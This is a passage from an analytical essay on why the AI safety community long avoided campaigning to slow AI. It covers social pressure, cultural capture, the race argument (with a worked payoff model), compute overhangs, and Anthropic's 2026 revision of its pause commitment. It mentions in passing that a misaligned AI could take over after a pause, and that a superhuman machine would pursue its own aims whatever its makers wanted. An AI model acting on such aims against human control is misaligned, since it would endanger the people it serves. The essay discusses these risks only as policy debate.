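- **Hope of living to see utopia.** If advanced AI would bring long and thriving lives, a delay costs later generations little. People alive today might die just before it arrives, so they are tempted to gamble on safe AI coming soon.
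- **Dislike of conflict.** Trying to slow AI means getting in the way of someone else's project. This feels hostile, and seems to need more justification than working on a project of one's own.
- **Alarming associations.** The idea of slowing AI makes people think of sabotage or terrorism, when it could mean lobbying laboratories to agree on when to pause the release of models. They drop the thought quickly.
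- **A near-taboo.** Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject, which might explain much of the silence but would itself need explaining.

She added two habits of thought that don't depend on wanting a particular outcome. People assumed that restraining a technology would be radical and unprecedented, and they treated any delay that could not last forever as worthless. She said the second diagnosis might be unfair, and she wasn't sure that the whole list fully explained the neglect.

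The Luddite motive has a little outside support from a reader who commented on Grace's essay and had also met the argument, or at least the instinct behind it. Grace replied that wanting some technologies and refusing others is not Luddism. If AGI will probably destroy the world, she argued, keeping it out of a high-technology utopia is like keeping out radioactive toothpaste. She suggested to people hoping for longer lives that narrower AI systems might do a lot for medicine without anyone building the dangerous kind.

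She also listed valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, such as nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. In one of her examples, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Yudkowsky had cited slow drug approval in 2008 as a reason to distrust regulators. Grace concluded from similar facts that regulators can slow a technology down even when it is extremely valuable and they know little about it. Both points can be right, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone should care much more about Grace's.

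The association with violence has since become harder to dispel. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages over a couple of years on the public chat server of the activist group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

### The charge of elitism

Holly Elmore made a harsher diagnosis in June 2025, when she accused effective altruism of a "serious courage problem" in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts she began in 2022. She wrote that many members cared more about belonging to a technical elite than about what happened to the world. In her account, they were afraid of opposing AI companies, losing face within the inner circle, and looking like Luddites who lacked the vision for the singularity. She said the chance to rally the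 public disappointed them because they saw themselves as a technocratic elite rather than as humble grassroots organisers.

Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, claims that many people in the field have wanted to build superintelligence since childhood. If so, their wish to build it came before the arguments about safety, and any strategy that required giving it up was at a disadvantage from the start. Leahy's claim closely fits Yudkowsky's account of his own youth, but it fits the effective altruists who came from global health much less well.

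Grace described pressures that could lead conscientious people to neglect a subject. Elmore says that people have their priorities wrong and have agreed among themselves not to notice. Her claim is much harder to establish, and the replies to her post show why. In a comment, the researcher David Denkenberger asked whether she had seen any polls. He guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists disapproved of how the laboratories behaved but would oppose a pause because they thought it would increase the overall risk. He cited the researcher Carl Shulman, but Elmore answered that Shulman had objected only to one side pausing alone, and that people's eagerness to read him otherwise was "telling".

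Her point about Shulman was factual, so Denkenberger could check it, and he did so by quoting Shulman at length. He conceded that Shulman might support a pause by all the great powers but thought Shulman would still prefer it later. The remark about eagerness is harder to answer, because once a critic treats a disagreement as a sign of the motive she suspects, almost no reply can count against her.

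Shapira raised the same problem when he interviewed Elmore. He argued that people don't fully understand even their own motives, and that two people who behave alike can have very different ones. He thought guessing at motives could be fun in private but was unfair in public. Elmore replied that the AI industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt. She said that people do misrepresent themselves, and that a rule against discussing reasonable inferences, which she called "toxic charity", helps them hide it.

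She is right that motives matter when the public has to take someone's judgement on trust. Outsiders can't check a researcher's claim that private conversations with a laboratory are worth more than a public campaign, so they should consider what the researcher would lose by saying otherwise. But an author's motives provide very little evidence about an argument that is set out in full. Whether a pause in one country would give another the lead, for example, doesn't depend on why someone claims it would.

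Critics can also turn this kind of explanation against the people who offer it. Elmore wrote that she felt betrayed by her former community, and that funders had turned down her applications because protests were not to their taste. An opponent could attribute her diagnosis to resentment, but that would not show that she is wrong. Grace's position is stronger here because she also answered the stated arguments against slowing AI one by one, and concluded only that the idea deserved more thought.

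### Capture without bribes

Scholars of financial regulation have faced the same difficulty for longer. The legal scholar James Kwak asked why American regulators so often adopted the banks' preferred policies in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In the traditional theory of regulatory capture, officials serve an industry for material reasons, such as the prospect of a better-paid job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that an industry can get much the same result without material rewards, because officials can sincerely come to share its view of the public interest, which he called "cultural capture". He argued that officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), or people in their social circle (relationships).

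Elmore made the same comparison to Shapira. She described a bank regulator who has his office in the bank and all his friends there, and who comes to feel that he works with the bank rather than for the government. Kwak tells a similar true story. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the institution's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

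Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most when officials and industry people are very similar, the industry has a social purpose that officials can identify with, it has high status, the two sides have many social connections, and the issues are so technical that nobody can easily tell who benefits from which policy. The AI safety community meets all five conditions. Its members and the laboratories' staff read the same blogs and sometimes shared houses. Anthropic presented itself as a company founded for the sake of safety. Experts still disagree about whether a delay would make AI safer.

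Unlike bank regulators, safety researchers have no legal power over the industry and no duty to the public. DeepMind and Anthropic also grew partly out of the safety community, whereas banks did not grow out of their regulators, so much of the common outlook existed before there was any industry to take advantage of it. "Capture" is therefore a poor word for what happened among the Extropians. It better fits the period after 2015, when wealthy laboratories had jobs, access and prestige to offer.

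Kwak recalled in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part of writing about his theory was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology, where regulators simply act on their views about the world. He wrote in his chapter that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. Social pressure mainly makes it easier to adopt, and harder to give up, beliefs that already have plausible arguments behind them. He still thought it would be a mistake to ignore the possibility of cultural capture, because rules that stop only bribery don't address any other kind of influence.

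The best single case in Kwak's *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) is an email from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of Goldman Sachs. One of the commission's lawyers had wanted to pursue senior executives. The head of the team responsible described such defendants in the email as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak took this as conclusive evidence that the official sympathised with a whole class of people because they were like him, but he admitted that the commission might have lost the broader case anyway. The email is evidence of the official's sympathy, but it doesn't show whether that sympathy changed the decision.

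*The moral critic of the AI industry*, which introduces an interview with Elmore, contains a similar admission from within AI safety. A well-known researcher had left a grant-maker to join Anthropic, after writing that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. The interviewer at first felt that the researcher deserved at least some understanding, but Elmore's much sterner reaction made the interviewer ask whether this had been too forgiving.

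### Identity

Kwak's account of identity relies on a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. In their theory, people see themselves as members of a group, feel satisfied when they act as they think its members do, and feel uncomfortable when they don't. So when a proposal sounds like something the group's opponents would say, a member has a reason to dislike it before considering its merits. She may ask for more proof than she otherwise would, or never mention the proposal at all.

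Experiments support the first part of this argument. In one study that Kwak cites, researchers sorted participants into groups on trivial grounds, and participants gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. In another, Swiss officers in training trusted their own platoon more than the others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Kwak reasonably infers that trusting one's own group can lead people to misjudge a policy, but these experiments measured only generosity and trust.

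People can also identify with a role. Kwak imagines two officials who both want ordinary people to be better off. One sees herself as a sophisticated steward of efficient markets and the other as a defender of the little guy. The first will be more likely to believe that higher late fees make credit cheaper overall. Two people in AI safety might likewise share every goal but react differently to the word "pause" if one sees herself as helping to steer the most important technology in history and the other sees herself as protecting the public from it.

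If identity influenced people's reactions, those reactions should depend on what a proposal is called as well as what it would do. Grace reported something like this, since her colleagues would discuss differential progress but winced at slowing down. But the two proposals are not quite the same, because differential progress lets a researcher work on something safer without obstructing anyone, while slowing AI now requires conflict. A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would describe one policy in both ways to people with and without a futurist past.

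The fear of being called a Luddite comes in two forms. The first, which Grace listed and Elmore attributes to the early community, is painful and concerns how people see themselves. The second is a prediction about how others would react. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who expected attempts to regulate AI research to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Byrnes could believe this without minding the word himself, and if he was right, it was a good reason for caution.

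An observation by Grace helps to separate identity from strategic caution as explanations. She pointed out that plenty of people outside the safety community had a stake in the matter, and that her colleagues overlooked them. Her colleagues asked what "we" could do, gave up when the answer was not much, and didn't ask who else might do it. Strategic caution can't easily explain this, because someone who worries only that the community will lose its friends in the labs should be happy for outsiders to campaign. Identity can explain it, although so can the ordinary habit of planning only for one's own group.

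Kwak also thought that beliefs people adopt through identity or for prestige would be hard to change. A corrupt official will change sides for a better offer, but someone whose sense of self is involved often can't see where her opinion came from, and argument may not move her. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore similarly predicted that effective altruists would be the hardest people to convince because they had invested the most in the existing story. Still, identity seems to have slowed people's changes of mind without preventing them. Grace had been arguing with people for months, and her impression was that they had moved towards her views. Yudkowsky changed his mind too, and Elmore told Shapira that this had been painful for his identity.

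The community's image of itself as clear-thinking may also have discouraged it from trying to slow AI. A later reviewer of Grace's essay saw how the community could gain ground by allying with people who disliked AI for unrelated reasons, but feared this would harm its "collective sanity and epistemics", meaning its ability to think clearly together. Elmore had noticed this worry in June 2022, when she wrote that effective altruists and rationalists were anxious about politics because success in it takes motivated reasoning.

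Someone who has never cared about spaceships or immortality can have this worry. A defender of the identity view might reply that rationalists' pride in clear thinking is also an identity, but the theory would then cover everyone who has values and acts on them. The theory is worth testing only if it specifies which identity was responsible, as the Luddite version does.

### Status

People treat high-status people better and copy them more, even when the status means nothing. Kwak describes an experiment in which some participants in a trivia quiz were labelled "stars", effectively at random, and then received better offers in a bargaining game. In another experiment, low-status donors were more likely to copy high-status donors than the other way round. This kind of imitation matters most on subjects that people find difficult to learn about for themselves, such as AI strategy, where nobody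 can try two strategies over the same twenty years and compare the results.

Elmore has written that effective altruists trained for technical safety research and that it carries the highest status among them. She thinks most of their reasons for dismissing a pause come down to protecting their reputation with the AI industry and their access to it. In another comment, she called a job at a frontier laboratory the "attractor" for people who train for safety work, and said that the whole movement's culture changes when its most talented members take such jobs. Newcomers will then admire, and want to resemble, people whose work would be among the first to suffer from a pause.

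By Elmore's account, the community also worried about looking weird. When she was new to the subject, she asked why it didn't simply talk to the public about the danger. She told Shapira the answer was that the idea sounded so weird that it put people off, and that looking weird was bad for the community, so it was better for members to fix the problem themselves. This is her recollection, but it is useful because it records a reason people gave at the time.

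The most direct testimony comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who replied to Elmore's post about courage. He wrote that he had struggled with the problem himself, especially while at OpenAI, and that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say there was a good chance of this killing everyone. He thought peer pressure, money and status had strong effects "including on people who think they are unaffected". His admission is stronger evidence than an accusation would be, since he had little to gain from making it. Still, he had left OpenAI by then, and people who leave may have felt the pressure differently from those who stay.

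If status matters, new positions should spread quickly once prominent people adopt them, even without a new argument. It would also make people more guarded in public than in private, and most guarded while they are trying to join a respected institution. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with the laboratories when he thinks it improves safety, reported the second kind of caution. He wrote that every time he met policy professionals in the field, they were terrified of saying "extinction risk" or "pause". He invited other insiders to correct him.

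These policy professionals could reply that they are saving their credibility for when it counts. An outsider cannot tell whether someone is keeping quiet as a tactic or out of ambition. The difference should show once that person has influence and either speaks up or finds a new reason to wait. Kran doubted that the tactic could work even for the sincere, because nobody listens to a person who reached the top without ever having an opinion.

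Grace offered some evidence from people outside the competition for status. She couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist gave her a long rant about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her excitedly and showed her a book about the future that he kept on the front seat. She tentatively guessed that the sceptics who wouldn't change their minds were concentrated in the intellectual circles closest to the safety community. Her experience suggests that safety people who called persuasion hopeless were generalising from the audience most caught up in the competition for status. It doesn't show that the public is easy to persuade, because these were friendly chats with people who had no reason to argue with a customer.

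### Relationships

Friendship can change a person's judgement even without shared identity or admiration. People care what their regular contacts think of them, and find it harder to harm someone they have met. Kwak argues that this pressure grows when others can see what a person does and when they expect to meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found both effects. A cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind her, who could watch her, but only if their shifts overlapped enough.

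It takes very little to start the process. Kwak quotes Steve Randy Waldman, a financial blogger who attended a meeting with US Treasury officials where the only material benefit was cookies. Waldman left more sympathetic to the officials and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak also cites the suggestion that regulators cooperate with firms because they want to avoid conflict at work, which is very close to one of Grace's motives.

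Some people in AI safety openly acknowledged the role of friendship. Grace summarises an argument from Scott Alexander that campaigning for slower progress would be "defecting" against capabilities researchers, who were good friends of the safety community. The argument held that their friendship was valuable both because it helped ensure that laboratories took safety seriously and because it was good in itself. The first reason is a strategic claim that someone could check, while the second is simply affection.

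Grace objected to describing calls for caution as "defecting". She argued that urging caution is a way of cooperating with AI researchers, because most of them do not want to destroy the world and the median researcher in her survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%. She also found it strange to call it cooperation when safety people kept quiet about what they wanted while the other side built dangerous AI. If they were afraid of how laboratories would respond, she thought they should say "we might get punished", which describes a risk, instead of using a word that makes speaking up sound like betrayal.

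Elmore proposes a way for people to notice the effect in themselves. She thinks it should hurt to work with AI companies, and that people should be looking for excuses not to, even when they believe there is an important reason to keep the relationship. In her experience, they look for excuses to continue instead. People can observe whether they feel they have to justify continuing or stopping, though this doesn't settle whether any particular relationship is worthwhile.

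If friendship softens judgement, people should go easier on laboratories where they have friends than on others that behave in the same way, and the effect should fade with distance. Elmore described a similar effect of distance. When Denkenberger guessed that most of the movement disapproved of the laboratories' behaviour, she answered that effective altruists in other countries might not support the companies, and directed her accusation at influential people in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. But people in those places also have different jobs and different information, and many moved there because of views they already held. Separating these causes would require following the same people before and after they moved, or comparing colleagues who do the same work but have different friends.

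The fear of losing friends may influence people as much as the friendships themselves. *You can just leave EA* tells effective altruists who value their friends in the movement that they can stay friends without the label, and that anyone who drops them for leaving was not a good friend. That may be sound advice, but a person can't learn whether a friend would drop them without risking the friendship.

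Social pressure can also lead people to support a pause. Elmore told Shapira that some people have no difficulty saying that AI companies should pause, while others feel it is too weird not to support a new technology and need like-minded people around them before they can speak up. PauseAI US tries to provide that group. Elmore blames social pressure for the community's silence, but also uses it as part of her plan to end that silence. Her opponents could say that her volunteers favour a pause because their new friends do.

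## The view that working close to the laboratories was a reasoned choice

Many people who stayed on good terms with the laboratories gave reasons for it, and a person's reasons can be sound even if they also like the people there. Scott Alexander set out much of the case in August 2022, after readers kept asking why AI safety people didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He admitted that the arrangement looked odd, and compared it to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which staff from Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. He still thought fighting the companies would be a mistake.

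### The race argument and the value of goodwill

Alexander expected a campaign to shame AI companies to do most harm to those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders relented or their staff quit, less careful companies would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook reached it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even at some expense. Regulation could slow Facebook too, but not China, so he added a third option in which China reached it in 2048.

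He said he had made up these dates, and he conceded that a thirty-year delay might allow a revolution in alignment. So the choice depends on how much safer the careful company would be and how much researchers could do with the extra time. Someone who thinks OpenAI's extra care would barely help should prefer the later date, whoever builds the AI. Grace similarly replied that it is futile for the careful team to win if it cannot make its AI safe enough for people to survive.

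Alexander also thought that the community would lose a lot by turning on the companies. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them the latest models. The field also needed to recruit from the wider world of AI research, where most people were neutral or mildly positive about safety. If the community turned on the companies, those researchers might start to see safety people the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies might also help with stopgap measures. One group was trying to get them to agree on a common policy for publishing dangerous results, and Alexander hoped that others might join the late pause Hassabis had talked about. Alexander found the case for breaking with the companies "pretty slim" by comparison.

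Alexander had considered other ways to slow AI, including a coalition with labour unions and privacy campaigners, and rules that would let only three big companies do the research, very slowly. He disliked such rules as "a sort-of-libertarian" but was willing to accept them. China seemed to be the biggest obstacle. When he told AI policy people how hard an agreement with China sounded, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point. But when he asked them what their plan was, they said that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret. He was therefore comparing the inside strategy with an alternative that nobody had worked out.

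### A model of the race

Grace examined the race argument with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build, and a side that builds loses 1 unit. If only one side builds, it takes 10 units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then added a probability, p, that disaster follows if one or both sides build, in which case both lose 10 units. If there is no disaster, a side that built alone still takes 10 units from the other.

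Suppose p is 0.5. If both sides build, each loses 1 by building and has a 50% chance of losing another 10, for an average of −6. If only one side builds, it loses 1 and is then equally likely to lose or gain 10, for an average of −1. The other side loses 10 whether disaster strikes or its rival wins. If neither builds, neither loses anything.

| Your average result when p = 0.5 | The other side builds | The other side abstains |
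|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You abstain | −10 | 0 |

Grace worked out the case in which the best choice is to do whatever the other side does, and described what happens when disaster is very unlikely or nearly certain. The thresholds below are not in her essay, but follow from her rules, with p as the probability of disaster. Against a rival who builds, building gives −1 − 10p and abstaining gives −10, so building is better if p is below 0.9. Against a rival who abstains, building gives 9 − 20p and abstaining gives 0, so building is better only if p is below 0.45. A player should always build when the risk is below 45%, match the other side between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%.

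The median estimate in Grace's survey, 5 to 10%, is well inside the range where a player should always build, which partly supports the race argument. But both players do better if neither builds. At a risk of 10%, each gets −2 when both build and 0 when neither does. So in this range a player has a reason not to stop alone, but both have a reason to want an enforceable agreement to stop.

At a risk of between 45% and 90%, neither side would want to break such an agreement if it trusted the other to keep it, but it may need a lot of trust. By the same arithmetic, at a risk of 50% a player should build if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that its rival will. At 60%, it should build only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to build.

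Grace warned that she had invented all the values. The most doubtful is the harm she assigned to disaster, because she made extinction no worse than losing to a rival. Raising that harm from 10 to 100 lowers the 45% threshold to about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because a side that abstains faces the same disaster if a rival is going to build anyway. On these assumptions, a terrible outcome is a strong reason not to start a race but no reason to stay out of one that others have already started, which is the situation that people who accept the race argument usually assume.

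This result also assumes that a second builder adds no risk. Suppose a disaster counts as a loss of 100 and the rival's project already carries a 10% risk of one. Joining is then worse than staying out if it adds more than 8 percentage points to that risk. A newcomer careful enough to lower the total risk has an even better reason to join. Anthropic and its critics disagree mostly about how joining changes the total risk, which nobody has measured.

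Grace also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one of her examples, your best choice is to put everything into safety, even though the assumptions seem to clearly favor racing. Misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is somewhat more likely than you to waste or misuse a victory. Putting everything into safety lowers your chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work also helps the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is worth more than an unsafe one for you.

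Grace's friends thought a rival's values mattered more than this. They thought even a small chance of survival was worth racing for, because a foolish winner might lock in bad values permanently. Grace suspected any humans with vast intelligence to help them would have a similar chance of creating a good future. She didn't claim to have settled the matter, and thought her models were probably not very good, but better than the intuitions behind racing.

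The simple game, in which two players each move once and both know the risk, leaves out a great deal. Real developers disagree about the risk, and one who puts it at 1% may build regardless of what others do. Developers can also speed up or slow down, monitor each other and negotiate, and governments can change what developers stand to gain. Grace noted that if fear of China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in a great position to propose that both slow down.

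The AI safety community is not itself competing in the AI race, so a researcher choosing between working at a laboratory and protesting outside it can affect the race only through what companies and governments then do. Even if a company has good reason to keep building, it doesn't follow that its allies in the community should keep quiet about wanting everyone to stop.

### Unused computing power

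Some people oppose a pause because chips would keep improving during it, which would make later progress more sudden. Defenders of Anthropic's founders gave the same reason for scaling up early. The unused computing power that builds up is usually called an "overhang". For example, if the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, a developer could buy four times as much after a four-year pause. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah added that algorithms would also become more efficient during the pause, so it would be easier for a misaligned AI that appeared afterward to take over.

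Grace described two related arguments. In one, developers can delay only for a limited time, perhaps because they have only a small lead over their competitors, and should save that delay for when AI is more advanced and safety research is more useful. In the other, pushing ahead now uses up room for growth, so progress has to be slower later. She knew of no decisive analysis of any of these arguments and thought they could all go either way.

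The size of the overhang depends on what a pause covers, because AI companies' spending helps drive the supply of chips. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, by Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the laboratories, pointed out in an exchange with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advice organisation, that these companies had been buying chips to the point of shortage. A long pause would cut that demand, though it wouldn't stop chips from improving for other uses. Governments could also restrict chip production and trade, which Grace listed among the ways to slow AI. So the overhang is a serious problem for a short pause in training, but much less of one for a policy that also limits hardware.

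The argument for saving a slowdown until later is compatible with advocating one, and arguably requires it. A company or country can't use its lead well at the critical moment unless someone has already worked out when to stop, how to check that others have stopped, and how to win political support. People who believed in a late slowdown therefore had a reason to start campaigning early, but Alexander's conversations with policy people suggest that few did.

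### Access to models and influence over their makers

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* defended working in AI against what it described as a growing fear of doing anything that might speed AI up. It accepted that government limits or an agreement between laboratories could be worthwhile, but objected to individuals withdrawing from the field on their own. It argued that there were more qualified alignment researchers than jobs, and that laboratories worried about risk paid for many of those jobs. Researchers elsewhere had less computing power and practical knowledge, and couldn't study the newest systems. The people building those systems would also be less likely to read their work.

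The same writer thought that withdrawal would make governments less likely to impose a pause. Governments listen to leading AI researchers, so if everyone worried about AI left the field, the remaining experts would tell them that there was no problem. The writer pointed out that the top signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk carried more weight with the public than Yudkowsky would have. But the first two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had become famous for their research long before they campaigned about extinction. Their example shows that eminent researchers are persuasive when they warn about AI, but not that safety people should take up capabilities research to become eminent.

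One commenter on the essay preferred to judge each job separately. Someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety can ask after a while whether she is doing so, and whether her colleagues are pressuring her in ways she wouldn't endorse. The essay's writer replied that people who withdraw fear making things worse more than they hope to make them better, and feel responsible only for harm they cause by acting. Elmore, on the other side, also sees a psychological bias in her opponents, and attributes their caution about protests to their attachment to status.

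Other defenders argued that a safety-minded person who joins a company changes it, and that if she turns down the job, the company will hire someone nearly as capable who cares less about the danger. In reply to Ellen, one commenter wrote that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a few persuasive people can make everyone else more careful. The commenter thought that even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, partly because colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried member of the safety team. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a laboratory's safety team gave the more modest reason that seeing how companies develop AI would help with predicting what happens next.

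Anthropic's earlier safety rules are some of the better evidence that people can influence a laboratory from inside. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adopted in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. The idea came partly from Holden Karnofsky, who worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the rules had led researchers to prioritise filters that stop people from using Anthropic's models to help make chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate to make the filters work, and he doubted they would have managed it without a public goal. He was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

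Anthropic (2026) also claims that the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months and helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. The timing fits, but METR had also been promoting the idea, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. The episode supports keeping good relations with the companies from outside about as much as it supports working for them.

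### Ngo's two scenarios

Richard Ngo argued for closeness based on the kind of people the community attracts. He was working at OpenAI when he described two possible futures in an online debate about pausing AI, and he added a note about this conflict of interest after a reader suggested it.

In the future he preferred, the safety community knows more about cutting-edge AI than anyone else. The best young researchers come to its events to talk about the models, as programmers once gathered in the early hacker scene, and pick up the main ideas of alignment while they are there. They experiment constantly and develop good intuitions about how the models work. When the public eventually demands regulation, plenty of competent people can take government jobs and make the rules work.

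In the other future, AI safety comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but alienates many of the most capable researchers. Ngo wrote that someone had already called a friend of his "worse than Hitler". Members feel guilty about paying for ChatGPT and treat despair as proof that a person takes the problem seriously. They exaggerate the dangers of current models to win support, and the laws they win are full of loopholes. They obstruct useful alignment research because it might help the companies, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power.

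Ngo said that he had exaggerated both scenarios and that he too wanted AI development to go more slowly. He asked people who campaigned for a pause to think about their effect on the community's culture, but did not ask them to stop. One critic responded with an opposite pair of scenarios, in which a technical community makes progress too slowly while drawing talent into capabilities research, and a protest movement builds a broad coalition and wins laws and international cooperation. Ngo's argument did not show that his scenarios were more likely than the critic's.

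The best part of Ngo's case is his point about knowledge, because governments need advisers who understand the models. But by his own account, the community had never been very close to his first scenario, since its enthusiasts had mostly discussed decision theory and abstract models of agents rather than real machine learning. The cultural harm of protest is also hard to judge from a few anecdotes. One reader, who had hesitated to pay for ChatGPT, didn't consider himself a Luddite and couldn't see why withholding money from a company he thought dangerous was obviously bad. Ngo answered that safety people who avoid cutting-edge AI are like would-be hackers who avoid computers, which seems right about researchers but doesn't address the reader's question about everyone else.

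### Whether safety jobs at laboratories do harm

Ellen thought that even technical safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic did more harm than good. He doubted that they could invent ways to control AI systems as fast as other engineers made the systems more complicated. Safety techniques also help companies turn models into products, and studying dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work. A company that looks serious about safety also finds it easier to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and sell its products.

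Joe Rogero reached the same conclusion in June 2025 in an essay on MIRI's site. Software engineers had asked him whether to work at a frontier laboratory, and his answer was always no. He credited the companies with important alignment research but thought it was too little and too late, because they spent far more on making AI powerful. He also doubted that insiders could sound the alarm. Companies would probably show their most sensitive work only to senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and there might be no single shocking fact to reveal. He thought steering a company from inside would be just as hard, because a newcomer would need to gain influence without absorbing the company's outlook and then push the company to act against its commercial interests.

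Rogero identified three assumptions behind the claim that it is better for a safety-minded person to take a laboratory job: that she won't speed up capabilities any more than the next candidate would, that she will improve safety, and that she has nothing better to do elsewhere. He accepted that the first might be true, but he saw little room to improve safety inside a company whose short-term needs shape the research, and he thought policy work was neglected and more promising than its critics believed. A laboratory's defender can accept much of this and still think the assumptions hold for some jobs, particularly for people who need the newest models for their research. To rule out every job, Rogero has to rely on his wider belief that the laboratories' whole approach to alignment will fail.

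Grace was more torn. She was particularly sceptical that having a caring person in the room helps, because on the usual argument for AI risk, a superhuman machine pursues its own aims regardless of what the people who switched it on hoped for. But she added that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

80,000 Hours had to advise readers on the disputed question. Ellen complained that its job board listed engineering and support roles that helped laboratories grow, and described the jobs as "handpicked" to help tackle the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings he had questioned. One of its staff answered that working in a laboratory could be the best step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. Another commenter asked whether these recommendations gave the companies some of 80,000 Hours' credibility, and whether having safety-minded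 people inside justified that. In May 2024, after its staff had become more worried about these companies over the past year, 80,000 Hours updated its guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024). The guide's overall view was that "it's complicated" and that the answer depended on the role, the company and the person.

That is sensible advice for one person, but it doesn't address the collective effect that concerned Ellen. A company's reputation hardly changes because of one researcher's decision, but it might if a whole movement sends its best people there. Nobody in the exchange tried to estimate how large that effect would be.

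### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy was the clearest promise of restraint that the inside strategy had produced. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It makes the race argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

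Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its leading competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. In Grace's game, promising to match the other side is the right strategy when the risk is between 45% and 90%. But Anthropic did not promise to delay if it is level with a reckless rival, the case that most worries its critics. By 8 July it had revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4 still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

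Karnofsky had pushed for the February change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He argued that the old rules would soon have required defences against state-backed hackers that no company could build in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He also doubted that anyone would take notice of a pause. Anthropic had activated stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that stopped work on such uncertain grounds would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

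His view of the race is less convincing. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by breaking a bargain that both would prefer to keep, because some companies just behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each side also gains when only the other one stops. To refute the comparison, he would need to show that these companies would also refuse a joint pause, and he chose not to name them. He said he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

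Karnofsky's case makes it hard to test whether closeness shapes strategy. When he helped design these policies in 2023, before he worked for Anthropic, METR's introduction to them already allowed careful companies to keep going if others did, so his job didn't create the exception. But he was engaged to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei by 2017, and there is no recent period when he held these views without close ties to the people who ran the laboratories.

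He also said that under the old promise, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He didn't think this had led staff to make unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to relieve the pressure by removing the penalty. That should make it easier to be honest about risk, but it also leaves less to stop the company when the risk is high. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Rogero had been telling engineers much the same thing about the laboratories.

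### Amodei's call to slow down

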